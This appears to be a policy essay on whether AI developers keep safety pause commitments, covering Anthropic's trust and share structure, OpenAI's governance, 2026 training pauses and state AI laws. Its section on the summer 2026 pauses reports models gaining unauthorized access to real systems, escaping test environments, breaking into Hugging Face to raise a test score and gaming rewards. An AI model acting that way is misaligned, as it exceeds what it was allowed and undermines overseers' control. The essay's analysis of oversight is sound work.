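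In April the trust used the new power to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. This apparently gave it four sitting directors out of seven, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that his seat was still empty in early October. That left the board split evenly between the trust's three directors and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could generally break a tie. For more than four months, he could therefore have decided any vote that set the trust's directors against the rest. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

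The trustees have also changed often. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he is not among the trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. That list has one vacant seat and four trustees, who are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of the four made a career in AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's judgment that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may still be well suited to standing up to a powerful chief executive, but they would depend on others to judge technical arguments for safety.

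Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and the company has to notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They can then argue their position through the directors they elected, but those directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and do not have to follow the trustees' instructions.

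The 2026 versions of Anthropic's safety policy gave the trust more direct powers. It can request outside reviews and veto reviewers. It can also decide on its own that the public version of a Risk Report omits too much. If the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, that decision makes a review compulsory. The trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

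The approval power comes closest to a veto over a dangerous model, but Anthropic can avoid triggering it. If executives argue that the model's absolute risk is low, instead of relying on a comparison with competitors, they can approve it themselves. An outside review is also likely to come too late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust and have 30 days to comment, but executives have normally decided by then. The board can also remove all these powers by amending the policy.

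### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust's designers also gave shareholders a way around it. In 2023, Morley and his colleagues described a "failsafe" against the trustees that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. The trustees and shareholders could also change the arrangement together, as could the trustees and directors until the trust could elect a majority of the board.

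Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected the mission in order to please Anthropic, the company would be unlikely to object, and members of the public would have no standing to enforce the terms themselves.

An early critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust's power depended heavily on how large a supermajority shareholders needed to override it. If they needed 90 percent of the votes, a few loyal shareholders could protect the trustees, but if they needed 60 percent, a few large investors might be able to remove them. Anthropic had not published the figure, and outsiders were still guessing in October 2026. That month, loops found nothing in the certificate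 that would let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The certificate also referred to a confidential voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors. Two weeks later, Bilanz's German version of the Wall Street Journal's account, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

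When the prospectus appeared, Mowshowitz read it to mean that the co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That would move this power from outside investors to people who know the company well and may care more about its mission. But the trust is supposed to check these same people's decisions, and many of them own a lot of stock.

### Control of the company after the stock offering

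In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the seven co-founders collective control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic went public two months later and has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
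| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, which they keep even if the company issues more stock or they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders' voting share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust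 to run Anthropic after that.

This structure protects a pause from investors who would replace the board to end it. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, by Zinner's figures, but neither can vote to replace a board that stops a training run. A hostile investor could not buy control on the stock market either. Google finances Anthropic and both companies sell it computing power, so they still have influence, but they would have to exert it through their contracts.

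The trust has less control than the phrase "elects a majority of the board" suggests. Ortutay reports that it elects three of the seven directors by itself. The general shareholder vote, which the founders control, elects three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the trust and the founders disagree, each can count on at most three directors, and the seventh, whom both sides accepted, has the deciding vote. Gadinis similarly warns that trustees who disagree with the board may not be able to remove a majority of it.

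How much this matters for a pause depends on the founders. They have said more about the dangers of AI than most executives, and in November they delayed a training run. These voting rights let them act on those fears without shareholders punishing them. But the rights protect them equally if they decide to continue development, and a self-binding commitment should hold even if the people who made it change their minds.

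### Legal scholars on the guardians of a mission

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, doubt that companies should give guardians the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. They could find only three companies that had ever done so: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gioino (2026) summarizes their paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

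When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. People then boycotted Unilever, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of its securities from their pension funds. In the following months, Unilever lost $20 billion or more in market value. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, including in the territories Israel controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

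Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can harm both the investors and the mission. The claim about the mission is more important here, because investors in Anthropic have had plenty of warning. It also seems sound for Ben & Jerry's, although Unilever's share price may have fallen partly for other reasons. But a license dispute differs from a decision to stop a training run. Unilever could reverse its directors' decision a year later and lose little by the delay. If trustees held up a dangerous model for a year, safety researchers would have that year to work on it, even if the company overrode the trustees afterwards.

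They consider Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's because investors could abolish the trust. Fried expects trustees who know this to push the company in a certain direction without going too far. But he was speaking in June, before the stock offering. If Mowshowitz is right about the new terms, the trustees now have to worry about founders and employees instead of outside investors. They would still have a reason to be careful, but mostly in disputes with management.

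The failsafe reassures Fried, who wants to keep guardians from ruining a business, but it worries the trust's early critics, who want guardians able to hold out when the business is at stake. The critics have the stronger argument for a pause pledge, because such a pledge is needed only when stopping would badly hurt the business. The design is better suited to influencing many smaller decisions over the years. The trust's lawyers called it a modest experiment, and Fried says it would need to work for 10 or 15 years before anyone copied it.

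He also points out that the trust has a drawback even when it works. Founders and investors must get one more group's agreement before they act, which can slow down a fast-moving business. For someone who worries about a race to build dangerous systems, that delay is at least partly an advantage.

### OpenAI's board in 2023 and its new structure

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. It had the legal power to stop the company's executives, and its directors had no duty to maximize anyone's profit. That November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors gave way, Altman returned, and the board members most concerned with safety lost their seats. Several prominent safety researchers later left to start competing companies.

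No court or investor overruled the board, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff, who could leave together and had somewhere else to work. Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, though he does not call them bad people or their decision wrong. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they turned against the founders. They might do better by objecting to one training run and leaving the chief executive in place, since employees would then have less reason to see the dispute as a contest over who leads the company.

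In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a PBC controlled by its nonprofit, which it renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints every director of the new company, whereas Anthropic's trust has full control over only three board seats. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto decisions that affect safety.

OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because they supervise charities and a charity had owned the business. They used that leverage to set conditions. Delaware's attorney general announced that on questions of safety and security, the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This binding obligation replaces the loose balancing of ordinary PBC law. The committee gained authority to require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model.

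OpenAI also cannot drop these conditions on its own. Fried predicts that if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. He thinks Altman would have a fair chance of persuading them. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can amend its safety policy without having to persuade anyone outside the company.

The arrangement's weakness is the people who apply it. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and Fried says Altman himself selected the current board. He doubts that these directors are any more constrained than those of 2023, and wants people to judge the structure by how it would work under successors who get along less well. That test is fair, but its result could go either way, because directors with no ties to Altman might finally use the committee's veto.

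### When a board approves a run that its framework forbids

Anthropic's current policy most clearly requires the company to delay when it is far ahead of its competitors. Suppose Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, no competitor is close to building one, and Anthropic's staff cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The policy then requires Anthropic to wait. Suppose the board still approves a four-month training run for an even more powerful model. It could have amended the policy first but chose not to, perhaps because an amendment would attract attention.

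The trustees probably hear about the run, since Anthropic has to brief them regularly on plans related to its Risk Reports. They can object, ask for more information and request an outside review. Their power to withhold approval does not help, because it covers reports that rely on what competitors are doing, and here the competitors are far behind. They can also replace the directors in the trust's three seats, but stopping the run takes four of the board's seven votes. If at least one of the other four directors objects, the trustees can replace any of their own directors who voted for the run, and the new board can cancel it. Of those four, the director whom the trust nominated is the most likely to object. If all four want to continue, the run goes ahead.

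Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but those with $2 million in stock can sue. To win, they would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have approved the run. Their best evidence would be minutes showing that the board never discussed the policy. If the minutes record an hour's discussion of the risks and benefits, the suit will probably fail, since the law does not require a board to follow a voluntary policy. The shareholders could ask for an urgent order to stop the run, but without one the suit would likely be too slow. The Delaware shareholders who lost in July 2026 had filed in 2025, and their case never reached trial.

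Shareholders who could sue may not want to. A successful training run could raise the value of their shares, and a court order to stop it could reduce that value. Someone who cared more about safety than money could buy 24,000 shares to bring the case, but the court would still judge the directors by the same lenient test.

Anthropic's employees have better information than the shareholders. Under the policy, they can report a violation anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. The company has to investigate, and must notify the board promptly if it confirms a material safety risk. But here the board already knows, because it approved the run. The policy also bars Anthropic from using contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Their strongest option is to refuse to work on the run. The company can replace a few people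 who resign, but if half of the researchers who know how to train the model threaten to leave, the board may have to give way, as OpenAI's did. Employees would have to organize this quickly, and they would be risking stock that the new model might make more valuable.

Delaware's attorney general has no special role in enforcing a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, because the statute reserves such suits for shareholders. The state can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abuse, but that would be an extreme response to one training run. Anthropic never belonged to a charity, so no attorney general could set conditions like those imposed on OpenAI. California's attorney general could perhaps act under the state's AI law, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI's board had approved the run, the foundation's committee could have tried to veto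 it, and the Delaware and California attorneys general could have asked whether the directors had considered only the mission.

Members of the public have no legal claim against the directors, even though the company's certificate names humanity as the intended beneficiary. Once they learn what happened, they can stop buying Anthropic's products or pressure politicians and journalists. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises to mention noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. If the previous report came out just before the run began, the next one might not appear until two months after the run ended.

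## Do companies stop when nothing obliges them to?

After February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained no general duty to pause, and a board that chose to continue training faced little risk in court. The company still held back parts of its work several times that year, and OpenAI stopped some of its training too. The summer pauses followed incidents in which models misbehaved. Anthropic says its delay of at least six weeks, which began in November, did not follow such an incident.

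### The pauses of summer 2026

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on August 31, describes what Anthropic stopped in response. Outside testers suspended their hacking tests of unreleased models, and Anthropic's staff briefly did the same. Anthropic also stopped training those models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks, for several weeks.

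Anthropic used the time to build software that detects when a model tries to break out of a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. By the end of August, the tests were running again and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better monitor.

Anthropic paused part of one stage of training and continued its other work. It released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the time it disclosed the pause, according to *anthropic has some alignment problems*. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither is stopping." They noted that Anthropic had previously argued it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. Outsiders learned of the pause only when most of it was over.

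The August account also revealed earlier interventions. In February, the month it withdrew its pledge, Anthropic threw away three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

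The old pause pledge would probably not have required any of this, because the problems lay in badly built tests and training tasks, not in a model that had crossed a capability threshold. A company that relies on its own judgment can, if it wants to, respond to dangers nobody thought of when it wrote its policy.

OpenAI's pause is harder to classify. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. But International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) attributes the August pause to OpenAI's conclusion that its work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, and OpenAI's framework still promises to halt development of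 a model that reaches the critical level. That pledge may therefore partly explain the two-week pause, though OpenAI might have been alarmed enough to stop without it.

OpenAI also installed monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools pause the work automatically, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. This small decision therefore doesn't depend on managers who might prefer to continue. OpenAI could switch the tools off, but someone would have to do so deliberately, and colleagues might notice.

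Google and Meta do not appear to have announced comparable training pauses, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) lists their models among those that escaped test environments that summer.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data. The delay runs from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress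 by January.

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed, because Amodei's essay described two other holds besides the six-week pause in training. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, which pushed back some launches. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop applied the six weeks to the public release and internal use of the latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, gave the right period for training but also described it as a pause in release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, correctly reported the pause in general release, which has no announced end date.

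Delaying a release loses the company sales right away, whereas delaying pretraining costs it little for now and means there is no new model yet to steal or misuse.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month | Flawed training tasks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; longer for some | Unauthorized actions by its models |
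| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face breach and possible critical hacking ability |
| By November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters below its standard for more capable models |
| By November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing and stronger monitoring |
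| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standard of security and alignment |

### Did Anthropic's policy require the delay?

Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had determined that it met its threshold for automated AI research. That may have satisfied the first condition for a delay under Appendix A of its policy, but the conditions about competitors were probably not satisfied.

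Anthropic must wait if it is clearly well ahead. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would find it hard to argue that nobody else was close. Anthropic must also wait if it has strong evidence that every close competitor can show its models are safe, which it could hardly have claimed after the escapes of that summer.

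The delay also does not match what Appendix A requires, which is that Anthropic wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Amodei announced a minimum period and said the company would extend it if dissatisfied, but he gave no test that an outsider could apply. In the essay, he described the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral." The threshold finding may still have influenced the decision, since both came in November, but the delay seems to have been discretionary.

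The old policy might have required a much longer delay, perhaps the multi-year halt that Karnofsky had feared. In November, Anthropic wanted better security too, but it could choose how much was enough. Still, the delay is new evidence that the company could have kept a pledge to pause for a short, fixed period.

### Investors and critics

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that they closed at $106.45, up 15.9 percent. With roughly 17 billion shares, the company's market value rose by about $250 billion in one day. Investors may have liked the delay, or they may have taken it as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. They may also have been reacting to rumors, which had spread over the preceding weekend,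 that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company did not confirm the rumors, and some experts dismissed them as overblown.

Whatever caused the share price to rise, shareholders did not visibly revolt over the delay, which came less than two weeks after the company's stock began trading. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who feared that going public would make any pause impossible. But because the price rose, the board has not yet had to defend a pause while it was falling.

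Much of the criticism reported alongside the delay predates it. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics wanted the company to give up a way of doing research, and a six-week delay does not meet that demand.

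A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing." Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later stages of training anyway, so it could announce a pause without much disrupting its work. Another commenter replied that a sham would be egregious after such a public statement, and that an employee would probably expose it. That is a reasonable answer to the suspicion of outright deception, but a weaker one if the delay was merely convenient, since employees might see nothing to report.

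Other measures suggest Anthropic made a real sacrifice. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company that only wanted a gap in its training schedule would not have needed to reassign them.

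### When companies went ahead

OpenAI did not stop when the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause in 2023. The company's first pause over safety concerns came more than three years later, according to Fortune.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down, and that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The November delay is evidence against that last claim, taken literally, but Anthropic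 kept developing models after its June statement.

Anthropic has made one small concession to those who want a ban on recursive self-improvement. After training each model that "advances the frontier," it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic calls the rule experimental, and the delay is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for legislation. But the company set the length of the delay in advance, so people inside it can tell whether the commitment has been broken.

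### How much a short pause reveals

Anthropic's old pledge lasted almost two and a half years and apparently never stopped a training run. Within nine months of dropping it, the company had paused some training and delayed a large run. This is weak evidence that companies don't need a pledge to show restraint, because Anthropic also had more reason for restraint in 2026. Models became more dangerous that year, and the summer's incidents made the danger easier to see. Politicians had also begun to threaten regulation. CyberScoop notes that a voter backlash against AI had helped to shape the midterm elections earlier in November, and that Democratic leaders had promised to make regulation a priority. A company that expects new rules has reason to look responsible before lawmakers write them.

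The other reading is that a short pause chosen by the company says little about a long and costly one. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company would or would not stop for a year if safety required it. A company of the first kind would have a 90 percent chance of accepting a six-week delay. One of the second kind might have a 60 percent chance, since the delay is affordable and brings good publicity. After seeing the delay, the outsider should raise the probability of the first kind from 50 percent to

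0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

Now suppose the company stops for nine months while a rival overtakes it. If the first kind would do this half the time and the second kind only 5 percent of the time, the probability rises to 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why one pause that sacrifices a lot would be more informative than several that sacrifice little.

Amodei's position supports the second reading. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. One of the company's defenders on LessWrong argued that if things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 percent when another company does, stopping alone would lower the odds of a good outcome. On this reasoning, Anthropic should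 accept only delays that fit within its lead.

The public record also probably makes companies look more willing to pause than they are. They announce many of their pauses, but have little reason to disclose that executives refused a delay recommended by staff. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with good actions that required substantial sacrifice, but still considers its safety culture inadequate. He had said that a long, costly pause would change his mind about the company, and a six-week pause during which the share price rose probably doesn't qualify.

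The evidence supports a limited version of the first reading. Companies have chosen to pause briefly, including once when no known incident forced them to. No leading company has yet chosen a pause long enough to lose its place, and the old pledge was meant for that situation.

Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than its decision in November. The first reading becomes much more plausible if security and alignment still fall short and Anthropic extends the delay, especially after a competitor releases a stronger model. If Anthropic starts on schedule without saying what standard it has met, outsiders will have learned little. It could help by disclosing how it used its chips during the delay. METR and the other evaluators who now have employee-like access could check that account and report how often executives overruled a recommendation to wait.

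Amodei hopes that responsible practices will spread through competition for staff and customers, so rivals' behavior will also be informative. OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails the same day, according to the headline of an updated report, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). A company gives up much less by endorsing rules for everyone than by delaying its own training.

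Anthropic may also make its use of this discretion more predictable. EconoTimes reported in October that the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap now includes a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, around the time the delay is due to end. The roadmap's goals are not binding. If the framework names the conditions Anthropic must meet before it begins pretraining a more capable model, outsiders will be able to check the next run against them. If it only contains proposals for governments, Anthropic will remain free to set a different standard for each model.

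## What would make a commitment harder to abandon?

Companies in other industries have also made public promises that nobody could enforce, and researchers have tracked two large groups of these companies. Chemical manufacturers that promised to run cleaner plants improved no faster than those that had made no promise. Among companies with targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020, almost a third never reported whether they had succeeded.

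### Pledges by chemical makers and carbon emitters

In 1989 the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers created a program called Responsible Care. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association sent no outside inspectors and had never expelled a member for falling short. AI companies' safety frameworks work in much the same way.

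King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected of a factory of its size and industry. The program had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

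Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and did not improve faster. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between firms. The industry cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half overall. After 1990, other firms improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to companies that had not joined. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier at first only because they reported their emissions more accurately.

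When every company has signed the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, so a careless company has good reason to sign. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

American nuclear plants seem to have done better with their own industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice shared its assessment of a member with the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They note that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can see what a company does and have no stake in the result.

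Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The targets came from CDP, the largest collection of companies' climate disclosures. Each ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought. Of these firms, 633 (61 percent) met their targets, 88 (8 percent) missed them, and 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on them before the outcome was known. Where the researchers could work out the outcome from a firm's reported emissions, 63 percent of the targets that firms had stopped reporting on would have failed.

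Jiang and her colleagues found no significant change, on average, in share prices, press sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after firms missed their targets. Yet press sentiment and ratings had improved when the firms announced those targets. Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, lost 4 to 6 percent of their market value, relative to what the researchers expected, around the time of the articles. If that pattern is typical, companies are penalized only when they admit a failure.

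Targets also disappeared more often where the law required environmental disclosure, in about 34 percent of cases compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and her colleagues suggest that firms are more tempted to drop a target quietly when missing it would be more embarrassing. Firms elsewhere may also report their successes less reliably.

These findings apply best to routine promises in a safety framework, such as testing every few months or publishing results. They are weaker evidence about a pause pledge, which requires little sacrifice for years and then a great deal at once. Regulators could count the tons of chemicals and carbon, whereas AI companies largely test their own models, so they can probably hide a broken promise more easily. But there are few frontier developers, and many people watch them. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge drew far more attention than a missed climate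 target usually does. xAI's removal of thresholds that its model had already exceeded, however, looks more like one of the vanished targets.

Lu, one of the three researchers, told Trellis that climate reporting needs agreed standards, legal enforcement and independent experts who discuss the results, all of which financial reporting already has. Several governments have begun to provide some of these for AI.

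### When the state can enforce a company's own rules

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The requirement to follow the framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, so a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt.

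The legislature listed ten subjects for the framework, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and risks from internal use, but set no standard for any of them. A company can choose a very high threshold and need not promise to pause when a model crosses it.

Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It needs nobody's permission and can make the change immediately. Suppose a framework forbids further training of any model that reaches a certain threshold, and a model reaches it on May 1. Continuing to train the model would violate the law, but if the board deletes the rule on May 2, training can continue legally, and the public might not hear of the change until June. The law therefore makes it harder to break a promise or change it secretly, but does little to restrain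 a company that is willing to amend it openly.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For the company in the earlier example, which would gain $4 billion by continuing, $1 million is 0.025% of the gain. The legislature did not specify whether each day of forbidden training would count as a separate violation, but even a thousand violations would cost the company only $1 billion. Executives might worry more about the lawsuit than the fine, since it could expose internal documents and end in a public finding that the company broke its word.

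SB 53 probably does more to help outsiders notice a broken promise. It bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who privately believed that a model had crossed a threshold would take a legal risk by denying it. The ban also covers statements made outside the framework, so it may apply to what a company claims about its voluntary policies. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law prohibits the company from retaliating.

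A developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. If that rule had applied in March 2025, there would have been much less to argue about when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

An earlier version of the bill required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Without audits, the attorney general depends on employees, incident reports and whatever the company publishes.

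### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York began with a tougher law and then moved it closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original law required a safety protocol that specified protections and detailed testing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that companies must instead publish a framework like California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

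The amended act still requires companies to follow their own frameworks and justify material changes, as Davis Polk notes. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. That may be its most useful addition, because a regulator can close a loophole faster than a legislature can pass a bill. The department might, for example, require companies to announce changes before they take effect, if the act gives it enough authority.

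The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its framework. Illinois tried to solve this with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

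The audit could expose a company that skips a test or fails to install a promised safeguard. It is less useful against a weak framework, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own rules. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. An annual audit could easily come months after a forbidden training run. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

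The European Union's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies promise. Williams and Freund note that the safety chapter of a code of practice details these duties. Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree to use them in deciding whether to proceed with a model. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which its board would at least have to take seriously. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is probably better suited to blocking a release than to stopping a training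 run.

| Law | Main duties apply from | Content of the framework | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The company decides, within ten subjects | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The company decides; a regulator can write rules | Supervision by the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
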